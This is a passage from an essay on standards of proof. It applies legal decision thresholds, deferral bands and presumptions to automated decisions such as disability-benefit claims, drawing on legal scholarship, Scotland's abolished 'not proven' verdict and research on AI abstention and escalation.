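The obvious way to compare the harms of the two errors is to ask people. Jellema reviews attempts to do this for preventive sanctions, which restrict someone's freedom because of what they might do. In 1993, Mossman and Hart asked people whether it was worse to be attacked by a man with a knife or to spend a given period as a patient in a state psychiatric hospital. The answers varied so much that an average would probably have been misleading. In 2011, Scurich and John asked about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought that one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when needed. The median psychiatrist thought that one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. Under Kaplan's formula, staff would need a 99% probability of danger to restrain someone based on the patients' answer,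 and 12.5% based on the psychiatrists'.

Jellema concludes that surveys cannot reveal society's view of the costs because society has no single view. That seems right about restraints, but a survey can still show whose interests a proposed ratio neglects. A hospital that consulted only its doctors would be unlikely to realize how strongly patients object. These studies also asked only about the two errors. Laudan and Saunders suggested asking judges or jurors how much they would pay to turn a false acquittal into a true conviction, or a false conviction into a true acquittal. These are the right quantities to ask about because they correspond to B and A in the formula, but the answers might vary just as much.

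An alternative is to use valuations already in the law. Günther does this for criminal trials, starting from the idea that punishment should fit the wrong done. On this view, a true conviction and a true acquittal are equally just, so both have zero loss. A false acquittal has a loss of one unit, and a false conviction has a loss of s units, where s grows with the severity of the undeserved punishment. The threshold is then s / (s + 1). Günther calculates s from the maximum sentences in Dutch law, counting every three years in prison as one unit. Murder carries up to 30 years, so s is 10 and the threshold is 10/11, Blackstone's figure. Shoplifting carries up to four years and a fine of €27,500, so s is about 1.35 and the threshold is 57%.

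The 30-year figure comes from the statute, but Günther chose the three-year unit. If one year counted as a unit, the threshold would be 97% for murder and 80% for shoplifting. Günther calls the calculation a proof of concept and leaves the unit and the shape of the scale open. Until someone can defend a particular unit, the method can rank crimes by how much proof they need but can't set their thresholds.

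Günther also wants the judge's starting probability of guilt, before any evidence, to be one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the judge starts at 0.1, and the evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 81, meaning that it is more than 81 times as probable if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. This gives the presumption of innocence a precise meaning. But if half of all defendants were guilty, evidence that strong would make guilt about 99% probable, so the real threshold would be well above 0.9. The judge would be protecting defendants through both the threshold and the starting probability, while the costs of error would justify only the protection from the threshold.

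Jellema prefers reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they agree. The article's example is an imagined sanction that would send repeat violent offenders to a closed treatment centre for up to two years if they are "likely" to commit serious harm. Jellema lists the costs and benefits of each outcome, assigns utilities, calculates the threshold, and asks whether that threshold is reasonable.

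Jellema first sets the values from a remark by John Monahan that leaving a dangerous person free might be ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. Leaving a dangerous person free is given a value of −1, detaining a harmless one −0.1, detaining a dangerous one −0.05 and leaving a harmless one free 0. The resulting threshold of about 10% is too low, because it would let a court lock people up on slight suspicion. Jellema then finds that Monahan was comparing three days in hospital with a killing. Two years of detention is far worse than three days, and most violence is not murder. Jellema's second attempt therefore changes the value of wrongful detention to −0.7 and that of correct detention to −0.35, which raises the threshold to 52%.

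Jellema proposed a threshold of about 50% before doing these calculations and stopped adjusting the values when the formula produced that figure. The method cannot show that 50% is correct to someone who does not already find it reasonable. But the calculation did prompt the discovery that Monahan's ratio needed correcting. Critics can also now challenge a specific assumption, such as the claim that two years of undeserved detention is less bad than a violent crime. A benefits office could publish its four values and let claimants' groups publish theirs.

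Someone still has to choose the values. Jellema cites scholars who think the choice belongs to lawmakers and appeal judges, much as Justice Black thought in *Winship* that it belonged to the New York legislature.

### One threshold or many

If the threshold depends on the costs of error, which differ from case to case, it is not clear why murder and shoplifting trials should use the same standard. Ross points out that Blackstone's ratio sounds much less plausible for minor crimes. Few people would rather free ten guilty murderers than wrongly fine one person £100 for stealing a chocolate bar.

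Lillquist argued that the vagueness of "reasonable doubt" is useful because it lets jurors demand more proof when more is at stake. He thought a flexible standard was better if the right threshold varies widely and jurors can be trusted to come near it. The right threshold does vary widely for preventive detention, at least. Jellema calculates that even within a single imaginary sanction, it could range from 9% (a few days' detention to prevent a murder) to 91% (two years' detention to prevent a minor assault).

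Decision-makers may not come near the right threshold. In a 2003 study by Monahan and Silver, which Jellema also cites, judges' thresholds for short-term commitment to a hospital ranged from 1% to 56%. This spread seems to reflect judges' different private standards more than careful adjustment to the facts. With such different standards, people in the same position get different treatment, and nobody can predict the result. Jellema describes several compromises, including a separate standard for each type of case and a narrow range, such as 87% to 92%, within which jurors can adjust. Such a narrow range helps little when the right threshold could be 9% or 91%.

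Ross worries instead that counting every consequence could make it easier to convict someone of murder than of petty theft. If murderers often reoffend and long sentences deter others, freeing a guilty murderer does great harm, which lowers the threshold. Ross finds this perverse and proposes a one-sided rule, under which a harsher punishment should raise the standard but the danger of releasing a guilty person should not lower it. A conviction permits the community to blame and punish someone, so the court must be surer when the punishment is worse, whereas an acquittal means only that the evidence was too weak. Günther's account is similar, since it keeps the cost of a false acquittal at one unit however serious the crime.

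Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes a point that counts against both of them. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, and multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change the threshold. Ross and Günther avoid this only by leaving the victims of freed offenders out of the calculation. There is a case for doing so when the state is about to declare someone a criminal, but it is much weaker when nobody is being blamed. In deciding whether to pay a disability benefit, for example, it would be odd to ignore the harm on one side.

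A court could instead keep one threshold and vary the penalty. In *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt*, Teichman (2018) describes the advantages of grading punishments by the probability of wrongdoing, so that weaker evidence leads to a lighter sentence. He argues that criminal law already does this to some extent.

One practical reason courts use few standards is that nobody could work out a separate threshold for every defendant. Ross notes that algorithms could remove this obstacle and asks whether we should want them to. Software can apply a different threshold to every file. It can also apply each one consistently, which the judges in Monahan and Silver's study apparently could not do. But a claimant might reasonably ask why her neighbour, with the same evidence, faced a lower threshold. The office would need to explain the difference in terms of the costs of error, and be willing to do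 so in public. It might say, for example, that she has no other income and her neighbour does.

### When the threshold changes behaviour

This approach takes the cases as given. A judge looks at the defendant in court and asks what would follow from each verdict. Kaplow, a law and economics scholar at Harvard, argues that this perspective misses the main reason for most laws, which is to influence what people do before they reach a court.

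In Kaplow's basic model, some people have the chance to commit harmful acts and others to do harmless things that look similar. Both groups know they might end up in court. If courts accept slightly weaker evidence, both face a higher risk of punishment. Some people in the first group then give up their harmful acts, which is deterrence, and some in the second give up their harmless ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. For instance, a doctor who fears a mistaken malpractice verdict may turn away high-risk patients. The best evidence threshold balances the harm that deterrence prevents against the benefits lost to chilling. It depends on how many people in each group are close to changing their minds, and on how much is gained or lost when they do.

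Kaplow finds "almost no overlap" between the factors behind the best threshold and those behind preponderance or reasonable doubt, which concern how likely it is that the person in court did it. Courts should demand very strong evidence when a harm is small and hard to deter, and many useful activities resemble it. Weak evidence may be enough for an extreme harm that is easy to deter and that little else resembles.

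Kaplow draws a comparison with medicine. Nobody would say that surgeons should operate whenever a disease is more than 50% likely, or that leaving ten sick patients untreated is better than operating on one healthy one. Doctors weigh how much the treatment benefits people who need it against how much it harms people who don't. This is a fair criticism of applying one fixed number everywhere, but it hardly applies to Kaplan's formula, which does the same weighing.

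A stricter standard can even lead to more wrongful findings of guilt. This can happen when police investigate each crime after it occurs. The stricter standard weakens deterrence, so people commit more crimes, police open more investigations, and more innocent people come under suspicion. Each innocent suspect is less likely to be found guilty, but there may be enough additional suspects to raise the total number of wrongful findings. Wrongful convictions can weaken deterrence too. According to Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, economic theory predicts that convicting the innocent damages deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty. The usual reasoning is that people have less to gain from obeying the law if they may be punished anyway.

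Allen and Stein (2013), in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, reject Kaplow's approach. Their most practical objection is about the information it requires. To set a threshold for trespassing, officials would need to know the harms and benefits of strolling across someone's land, of a young couple parking there, of dumping clean soil, and of dumping toxic waste. People would then change their behaviour to exploit the thresholds, and officials would have to start again. Kaplow concedes that the necessary evidence "is not readily available" and presents his article as a conceptual first step. The objection therefore defeats a programme of reform that Kaplow only partly proposes, and it does not refute his claim that traditional standards lack a welfare basis.

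Allen and Stein's best answer to that claim is that other legal rules already do the weighing. In negligence cases, courts consider whether a precaution was worth its cost. Criminal law usually punishes only people who knew or suspected what they were doing, which protects those who act innocently. Once these rules have separated harmful conduct from harmless, courts only have to determine which kind occurred, and preponderance gets the largest number of cases right. This explains why a crude standard can do reasonably well, but it does not show that 50% is the best figure. The negligence rule defines carelessness without accounting for how many careful doctors will stop taking risky patients for fear of a mistaken verdict.

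Allen and Stein also accuse Kaplow of ignoring base rates, such as how common a disease is among the people tested for it. Base rates matter here for the same reason as in the blood-match case, but Kaplow's model does include them, through the number of people in each group who might change their behaviour. Allen and Stein's own medical example assumes that 99 of every 100 people above the cut-off have the disease, a figure that already takes the base rate into account.

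Kaplow treats decisions about the future, such as approving a drug or granting a licence, as a separate category. There is less past conduct to deter, so the best rule is much more like a doctor's choice of treatment. A benefits decision mostly belongs in this category, except that if the office wrongly denies many claims, some people who qualify will hear about it and never apply. They have no files, so they won't appear in any audit of the system's decisions. If the office bases its error-cost ratio only on its files, it will give too little weight to wrongful denials.

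### Borrowing a legal number

Kaplan's formula needs only a probability and the costs of two errors, so it applies to an AI system as well as to a judge, provided that the system's probabilities are calibrated. Some tests of language models already use the same arithmetic by stating a penalty for wrong answers.

A threshold taken from law implies a ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error. An office that uses 73%, the judges' average for clear and convincing evidence, is treating a wrongful denial as about 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment. A ratio that suits confinement in a mental hospital may not suit a disability benefit. If an appeal takes a year and the claimant has no savings, a wrongful denial may be 20 times as bad as a wrongful payment, and the threshold should be about 95%. If a phone call can restore the claimant's payments within days, the ratio may be close to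 one. Two offices running the same software on the same files could therefore be right to use different thresholds.

Sometimes the legal threshold fits. Suppose the office also uses the system to sort incoming letters between two departments, and a letter sent to the wrong one arrives a day late in either case. The two errors are equally bad, as Harlan thought they were in a private suit over money, so "more likely than not" is the right rule. With the disability claim, the office can also have a caseworker review the file, an option that a judge at the end of a trial lacks. The review has a cost too, and a formula with only two actions leaves out that cost.

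## Adding a third option: act, refrain or defer

A caseworker's review can be added to Kaplan's formula as a third action with its own cost. With three actions, the benefits office needs two thresholds. The system approves the claim below the lower threshold, denies it above the higher one, and sends anything in between to a caseworker. Courts have had little need for a third action. The English judge Lord Hoffmann, whom Ross quotes, described the law as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1", meaning that a court must find either that the disputed event happened or that it did not.

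### Two thresholds from three costs

Let p be the probability that acting is right. For the benefits system, acting means denying the claim and refraining means approving it, so p is the probability that the claimant does not qualify. Let A be the cost of acting wrongly, R the cost of wrongly refraining, and d the cost of deferring. Assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly, so that d covers only the reviewer's time and the claimant's wait. The expected costs are then

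acting: (1 − p) × A

refraining: p × R

deferring: d

Refraining has a lower expected loss than deferring when p is below d/R, and acting has a lower expected loss than deferring when p is above 1 − d/A. Between those two values, the system should defer.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this kind of rule to work that C.-K. Chow published in 1957. Computer scientists call it Chow's rule, and in its simplest form every error has a loss of 1 and declining to classify a case has a loss of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version, in which the thresholds are c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the classifier answers only when it gives one class a probability above 80%. If c is 0.5 or more, declining never helps, because deciding by coin toss has an expected loss of 0.5.

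Suppose the benefits office assigns a loss of 9 to a wrongful denial and a loss of 1 to a wrongful payment. Kaplan's formula then gives a two-way threshold of 0.9. The number of files the system should decide alone depends on the loss assigned to a review.

| Cost of deferring (d) | Approve below | Deny above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.994 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.944 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If a review costs half as much as a wrongful payment, the file that scored 85% goes to a caseworker. If a review costs 0.9 times as much, no score leads to a review, and the system approves the claim as it would under the two-way rule.

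The band closes at d = 0.9 because denying and approving both have an expected loss of 0.9 when p is 0.9, and at any other probability one of them has a lower expected loss. The office can therefore keep its expected loss to 0.9 or less by deciding at once, so it should not defer if d is higher than that. In general, deferral is worthwhile for some cases only if d is less than AR/(A + R).

The two thresholds thus meet at the two-way legal threshold when review costs too much to be useful. Whenever review is worth its cost, the legal threshold lies inside the band between them. If an office let its system deny claims at 90% because a judge who weighed errors the same way would do so, it would be denying too readily, since it could have the file reviewed instead.

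When the cost of review is low, however, the system's confidence must be very well calibrated. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same upper threshold for language models that can either carry out their own decision or escalate it, and proves that a constant bias in the model's confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. With d at 0.05, the benefits system should deny only above 99.4%. If it overstates its confidence by one percentage point, it will start denying claims at a true probability of 98.4%, where the expected cost of a denial is 0.14, almost three times the cost of a review. An auditor would need to check many hundreds of files to detect this bias.

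It is less clear how precise the probabilities must be in general. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But the 2020 analysis of the two-class rule points out that a classifier only has to place each case on the correct side of each threshold. With a cut-off of 80%, mistaking 88% for 96% does not change the decision. The objection is therefore strongest where many cases lie close to a threshold.

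### When the cost of deferring depends on the case

So far, the loss from deferring has been the same whatever the truth is. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) drops that assumption for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The robot can carry out an instruction, refuse it, or ask about it. The loss is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear and permitted one. The loss from asking is 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe, because the person may insist and the robot may then carry out the unsafe instruction.

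Under these costs, if the only doubt is about safety, the robot should carry out the instruction when it is more than 18/19 (about 95%) likely to be clear, refuse below 40%, and ask in between. If the doubt is whether the robot can do the task, the thresholds are 67% and 25%, because a failed attempt does much less harm. The confidence needed for the same action therefore depends on what might be wrong with it. In tests with three small language models, Derner's method carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. That result is partly due to the high cost assigned to unsafe actions, and Derner describes the costs as a statement of preference, not an estimate.

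Human reviewers also make mistakes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) writes the cost of consulting an expert as a fee plus the expert's own error. Suppose that caseworkers decide 5% of files wrongly, whether or not the claimant qualifies. The cost of deferring becomes

d + 0.05 × [pR + (1 − p)A]

With A at 9, R at 1 and d at 0.5, this comes to 0.95 − 0.4p, and the band narrows from 0.50–0.944 to about 0.68–0.94, almost entirely at the lower end. If a claimant is 60% likely not to qualify, approving her claim has an expected loss of 0.6. Review has an expected loss of 0.71, made up of 0.5 for the caseworker's time and the claimant's wait, and 0.21 for the caseworker's possible mistakes. Most of the 0.21 comes from the small chance of a wrongful denial, which automatic approval avoids.

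With that penalty for deferral, the band disappears if caseworkers get more than about 22% of files wrong. An office should estimate their error rate from the files it would pass on to them, because those are the difficult ones. A caseworker who errs in 5% of all files may well err in a much larger share of these.

### Queues, delay and further evidence

The loss from deferring a file also depends on how many others are waiting for review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers queries or passes them to a limited pool of experts. The loss from deferring a query includes the expert's time and the extra delay to every query behind it in the queue. As the backlog grows, the model must give answers that are less certain, and when the queue is full it cannot defer at all.

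The effect on the benefits office could be large. Suppose that a review takes 0.3 units of staff time, a caseworker finishes one file a day, and each day before the claimant gets an answer costs 0.02. Even without counting the delay to later files, the thresholds move a good deal:

| Files already waiting | Cost of deferring | Approve below | Deny above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.964 |
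| 20 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 29 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In a quiet week, a claimant at 93% gets a human review. With 20 files waiting, the system denies her claim without one. This minimises expected cost given the number of caseworkers, but it is hard to defend to her because nothing about her case has changed. A court does not convict on weaker evidence when it has many trials waiting. The office also controls part of that cost through staffing. If it cuts staff, the formula will produce more automatic denials, so an office that reports only that its system follows the optimal rule leaves out its own important decision about how many caseworkers to employ.

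Deferral can also mean gathering more evidence before deciding. Suppose the office can order a medical report that is correct nine times in ten, whether or not the claimant qualifies. Without the report, the system would approve the claimant who is 85% likely not to qualify, at an expected cost of 0.85. If the report goes against her, the probability that she does not qualify rises to 98% and the system denies the claim. If the report supports her, the probability falls to 39% and the system approves. Averaged over both results, the expected cost drops to 0.22, so the report is worth up to 0.63 units. If it costs less than 0.28, it is better than an infallible caseworker at 0.5.

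Evidence has value in this calculation only if it could change the decision. The same report is worth nothing for a claimant at 20%, because even an unfavourable result would raise the probability only to 69%, and the system would still approve the claim.

Reviews also provide evidence about the system. In Saketos and colleagues' setting, the system gets feedback on an answer only if it deferred the query and an expert has finished with it. If it overestimates its accuracy at some confidence level, it stops deferring those queries and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore starts with a low estimate of its own accuracy, which makes it defer more until experts have checked enough answers. Their model assumes that experts are always right, but a real system could also learn its reviewers' mistakes. The lack of feedback is still a problem for any office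 that reviews only uncertain files. A new benefits system should probably send caseworkers some high-confidence files too, even when the expected harm from an error wouldn't justify the review by itself.

### Starting from an acceptable error rate

All of these thresholds depend on losses that an office may not know or be able to agree on. Many engineers instead choose an acceptable error rate and look for thresholds that achieve it. In selective classification, a system answers only some cases and aims for a given accuracy on those. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, show that if a classifier may leave enough cases undecided, it can reach any chosen error rate, including rates that no classifier could reach if it had to answer every case. They then minimise the share of undecided cases.

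MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example in the software library's documentation, uses a simulated language model to check answers for hallucinations, here meaning claims that the source text does not support. The model scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to how likely it is to contain one. The user wants at least 80% of flagged answers to contain hallucinations, at least 85% of cleared answers to be sound, and no more than 20% abstentions. The program tries pairs of thresholds on a sample of answers with known labels, keeps the pairs that meet all three targets with 90% statistical confidence, and chooses the one with the fewest abstentions. With the chosen thresholds, the model clears answers that score 0.40 or less, flags those that score 0.50 or more, and abstains in between. On new answers, 88% of its flags are correct and it abstains about 8%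 of the time.

An office can verify a target like this by auditing a sample of decisions, and claimants can understand it without knowing decision theory. But the target applies to the flagged answers as a group, whereas a standard of proof protects each person individually. Under the formula that generates the simulated scores, an answer scoring exactly 0.50 is equally likely to be sound or hallucinated. The model flags it anyway, because answers with much higher scores bring the average up to 88%. A criminal court that worked this way could convict someone on even odds as long as most of its other convictions were nearly certain.

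The method also still requires a judgement about how bad each outcome is. The two thresholds in the example would minimise expected loss if missing a hallucination were about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and abstaining were half as bad as a false alarm. Perhaps those values are reasonable for some users, but nobody chose them. It is also hard to see what could justify the targets of 80% and 85% apart from the harm that errors do and the drawbacks of avoiding them.

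Meeting a strict error target can be costly. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) compares ways of combining AI scores with human checks. Its proposed mixed policy costs 714 units when the target for each type of error is 5%, 1,093 units at 1%, and 2,081 units at 0.01%. Using people alone costs 1,102, 1,718 and 3,421 units at the same targets. Someone deciding whether to tighten the mixed policy's target from 5% to 1% still has to weigh the errors avoided against another 379 units of cost. An error target seems most useful as a public commitment that an office makes after it has considered costs, and as a way to check whether its system meets that commitment.

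Other cut-offs are not based on a cost or an error target. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes a three-level scheme in its *Confidence Thresholding*, in which a system might act alone above 95% confidence, seek further checks between 70% and 95%, and receive extensive oversight below 70%. The example figures are 98% and 85% for a self-driving car changing lanes, and 90% and 70% for approving card transactions. The Institute presents all these figures as illustrations, without deriving them, and warns that choosing thresholds takes care and expertise.

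Under the two-threshold formula, 90% is the right threshold for acting if a wrong action is 10 times as bad as a check, 95% if it is 20 times as bad, and 98% if it is 50 times as bad. A ratio of 10 might be about right for a small card payment, but 50 looks far too low for a lane change if a mistake could kill someone and the alternative is a brief sensor check. Having two levels of review is easier to defend than the figures. In the card example, the middle band gets further automated checks and only the least certain transactions go to a human analyst. This uses cheap, fallible checks when an error is fairly unlikely and saves analysts, who cost more, for when an error is more likely.

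A system can also have reasons other than low probability to defer a case. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguous cases, in which the evidence points both ways, from novel cases, which resemble little or nothing in the training data. A system may report 99% confidence about a novel case, and a threshold on that confidence will not flag it for deferral.

### Third verdicts in criminal courts

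Some criminal courts have had more than two verdicts. For about three centuries, Scottish juries could find an accused person guilty, not guilty, or "not proven". The last two were acquittals with the same legal effect. Nobody ever officially defined the difference, and Scotland's highest criminal court once warned that it would be "highly dangerous" for a judge to try explaining it to a jury. In *Need verdicts come in pairs?*, Laudan (2010) suggests that "not proven" might cover a probability of guilt between 50% and about 95%, but calls this only a conjecture. Research that Laudan cites found that "not proven" verdicts made up a third of jury acquittals.

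A "not proven" verdict ended the case rather than deferring it, although it looks like the middle band of a three-way rule. The accused went free, and prosecutors could not try the case again. The verdict only signalled something to the public about the strength of the evidence, and even that was unclear because it had no definition.

Scotland abolished the "not proven" verdict in new trials from 1 January 2026. The Scottish Parliament passed the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* in September 2025, by 71 votes to 46 according to STV News' *Scotland's not proven verdict abolished in all new trials*. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, Justice Secretary Angela Constance says that many people misunderstood the verdict, that no statute defined it, and that it could deny complainers closure while leaving a "lingering stigma" on the accused.

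Campaigners also believed that the "not proven" verdict let guilty people go free. According to Ross, Rape Crisis Scotland pointed out that it accounted for 44% of acquittals in rape cases and 20% in others. Those figures alone cannot show that juries would otherwise have convicted, and experimental results conflict. Ross cites Scottish research suggesting that a third verdict makes juries less likely to convict. Laudan cites a 2007 study with mock jurors whose results, in its authors' words, "flatly contradicted" that idea.

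The Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) calls the not proven verdict a longstanding safeguard against miscarriages of justice. Partly in response to such concerns, the Act that abolished this middle option also raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of the fifteen jurors to ten.

An AI system can easily reproduce the weaknesses of "not proven". If the benefits system marks a file "uncertain" and nobody reviews it, the claimant is in effect denied and also left under suspicion. Laudan argues that every verdict should have its own legal consequences, and sketches four: guilty, probably guilty, probably innocent, and innocent. The prosecution would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt for a verdict of "guilty" and by a preponderance of the evidence for "probably guilty". The defendant would have to prove innocence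 by clear and convincing evidence for a verdict of "innocent". If neither side met its burden, the verdict would be "probably innocent".

Picinali (2022), in *Justice in-between*, makes a book-length case for verdicts between acquittal and conviction. The argument uses the same decision theory as the deferral band, and Smith, in *Blame, Punishment and Intermediate Options*, illustrates it with invented values:

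| Verdict | Guilty defendant | Innocent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Acquit | −5 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1 | −50 |
| Convict | 5 | −100 |

With only two verdicts, the court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 91%. With all three, the intermediate verdict is best between about 89% and 93%, and this narrow band would vanish if the intermediate verdict were worth 0 instead of 1 for a guilty defendant. The band is narrow because a half-punishment is too harsh for an innocent person and too lenient for a guilty one, and its only merit is that it avoids the worst outcome. A review can lead to the right answer, so the deferral band in the benefits example can stretch from 50% to 94%. Paying the 85% claimant 15% of her benefit, like the intermediate verdict, would be a compromise that is wrong whether or not she qualifies.

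Siegel and Strulovici (2016), in *Improving Criminal Trials by Reflecting Residual Doubt*, would instead divide convicted defendants between two verdicts, with a shorter sentence where more doubt remains and a longer one where guilt is clearer. They prove that a suitable pair of sentences can improve on a single one without convicting any more innocent people. They also find that the third verdict generally makes gathering evidence more valuable, which answers the worry that a middle option would make courts less diligent.

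Smith's more basic objection is that intermediate punishments seem to conflict with how people ordinarily understand blame. Suppose a school principal gives a pupil a week of detention for defacing textbooks, then hears that he may have an alibi and cuts it to two days. Most people would say that if she doubts his guilt, he should get no detention. The strength of the evidence can determine whether to blame someone, but it does not seem to determine how much. The objection does not apply to deferral, since it would not seem strange for the principal to look into the alibi before deciding.

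Two legal devices come closer to that. Picinali proposes a "conditional acquittal" for cases with substantial evidence of guilt that falls short of the criminal standard. Duff (2024) explains in *Justice In-Between?* that its main effect would be to allow a retrial if significant new evidence emerged. The accused would go free in the meantime, but might live for years under the threat of another trial. The second device is remand. Appeals courts already routinely remand cases, sending them back to a lower court or an agency. They can ask for further findings of fact when the existing ones do not support a decision either way, and they specify in the order what the lower body still has to resolve. A benefits system that escalates a file could likewise show the caseworker which question its 85% depends on, so that she does not have to review the whole file again.

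## Presumptions: who benefits from doubt

While an escalated file waits for a caseworker, the claimant either receives money or doesn't. The law settles such questions with presumptions. A presumption determines what a decision-maker must accept as true until the evidence against it meets the threshold, so it usually determines the default outcome too.

Two people with the same probability of qualifying for a benefit can get different results under the same threshold if the presumptions differ. Suppose a benefits system estimates that two women each have a 70% probability of qualifying for disability benefit. One is applying for the first time, and the office presumes that an applicant does not qualify until it is 80% sure that she does, so she gets nothing. The other has received the benefit for years, and the office presumes that a recipient still qualifies until it is 80% sure that she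 doesn't. The probability that she doesn't qualify is only 30%, so she keeps the benefit.

The office could drop the word "presumption" and say that it pays applicants who score above 80% and recipients who score above 20%. The presumption therefore matters only for people who score between 20% and 80%. If the threshold were 95%, the presumption would decide every case between 5% and 95%. If it were "more likely than not", the presumption would decide only cases at exactly 50%. A claimant who knows which side the presumption favours thus learns little from it unless she also knows the threshold.

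### Two readings of the presumption of innocence

Some people think the presumption of innocence requires jurors to begin the trial believing that guilt is improbable, and to revise that belief in light of the evidence. Others think it requires only that jurors acquit unless the prosecution proves its case, whatever they believe about the accused.

Geoffrey Corn, a professor of criminal law and former army intelligence officer, writes that the presumption of innocence gives the prosecution the burdens of both production and persuasion. His commentary appears in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series on the US military's law-of-war manual. Corn thinks that telling jurors to presume innocence has "virtually no meaning" unless someone also tells them what it takes to rebut the presumption.

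The first reading is useful for stopping jurors from reasoning that the police usually arrest the right person. But it is hard to say how low the starting probability should be. It can't be zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. Günther's proposal of one minus the threshold gives a definite figure, but it protects the defendant twice, through both a low starting probability and a high threshold for conviction.

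For an AI system, the two readings lead to different designs. Suppose that 30% of the recipients under review do not qualify, and that the evidence in one file has a likelihood ratio of 20 against the recipient. A system that starts from the true base rate of 30% arrives at a 90% probability that she does not qualify. A developer who wanted to protect recipients might make the system start from 10%, which would give 69%. If the office stops payments only above 95%, she keeps her money either way. But the second system is badly calibrated, and a caseworker who sees 69% will think she is much more likely to qualify than she is.

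It seems better to leave the probability estimate unchanged and build the protection into the threshold and the default, where the office and its critics can see it. A lower starting probability is justified only when it corrects a mistake, such as counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a data mismatch caused the office to review a file. A system that starts from the base rate among reviewed files and then adds the mismatch as evidence counts the mismatch twice. A juror makes the same error by treating the arrest as evidence and then also counting the evidence that led to it.

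### Rebuttable presumptions

Some presumptions are absolute. English law presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, and no evidence can change that. Most presumptions are rebuttable, so contrary evidence can displace them. For instance, American courts presume that a properly addressed and stamped letter reached its destination.

Suppose the office posts a letter asking a recipient to confirm her details, hears nothing, and stops her payments. She swears the letter never came. Assume the office has to prove it did. Evidence scholars have long disagreed about what should then happen to the presumption of delivery. James Bradley Thayer, writing in the 1890s, thought it disappears once the other side produces enough evidence to support a contrary finding. The office would then have to persuade the judge that the letter arrived, relying on the fact that most letters do. Edmund Morgan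 thought this made presumptions too weak. He thought a presumption should shift the burden of persuasion, so the recipient would have to persuade the judge that the letter did *not* arrive. If the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced, she wins on Thayer's view and loses on Morgan's.

The US Federal Rules of Evidence are closer to Thayer's view. In civil cases, unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise, a presumption shifts the burden of producing evidence but not the burden of persuasion.

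Thayer's view suits presumptions that exist to save work, such as the presumption that a posted letter was delivered. It is much less suited to protective presumptions. If an office tells its software to presume that existing recipients still qualify, and one unfavourable doctor's report is enough to remove the presumption, recipients lose the protection when they need it. The instruction "presume that she qualifies" is incomplete until the office has decided whether some contrary evidence ends the presumption or only proof does.

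### Why a court must decide

Courts need rules of this kind because they are not allowed to leave a case undecided. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) explains that a judge cannot answer "non liquet" ("it is not clear"), even when the law has a gap. When the gap is in the evidence, the burden of proof settles the case.

One reason for the duty is that refusing to decide would still favour somebody. If a lender sues over an unpaid loan and the judge declines to rule, the borrower keeps the money and nobody has to justify that outcome. A burden rule may produce the same result, but openly, and an appeals court can check whether the judge applied the rule correctly.

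Linna and Linna point out that these rules can be complex and are often unwritten. They warn that an AI system that decides a case on weak evidence without applying the rules would bypass "a cornerstone of procedural justice". A model might do this by picking the more plausible story when one side had to prove its story by clear and convincing evidence.

When an AI system defers, whoever set its default has in effect decided what happens to the person while they wait, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision.

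### The benefit of the doubt for veterans

Under American veterans' law, as in Bufkin's case, the claimant wins if the evidence is in approximate balance. *Gilbert v. Derwinski* (1990), an early case on the rule, concerned Norman Gilbert, who said he had injured his back in Korea in 1956 when he fell while carrying a machine gun. The Board of Veterans' Appeals rejected his claim, finding that any injury in service had been short-lived and that the benefit of the doubt did not apply. The federal court that hears veterans' appeals sent the case back because the board had not adequately explained why. The judges compared the rule to sandlot baseball, where a tie goes to the runner, and ranked it below preponderance among the standards of proof.

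The regulation behind the rule uses the phrase "reasonable doubt", but here the doubt helps the veteran making the claim, whereas in a criminal trial it defeats the side asking the court to act. The doubt must be substantial, and a remote possibility isn't enough. It can help a veteran even when there are no official records, particularly if the injury happened in combat or under similar strain. This is sensible because soldiers in combat are often unable to complete paperwork, so a missing record is weak evidence that nothing happened. An AI system trained mostly on peacetime files could easily learn to treat a missing record as strong evidence instead.

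Nobody has fixed a number for "approximate balance". If it covers everything from 45% to 55%, a veteran wins when the claim is at least 45% likely to be valid, and still loses at 40%. By Kaplan's formula, a 45% threshold means treating a wrongful denial as about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful award, which is only a mild preference for the veteran.

### Doubt about who is a civilian

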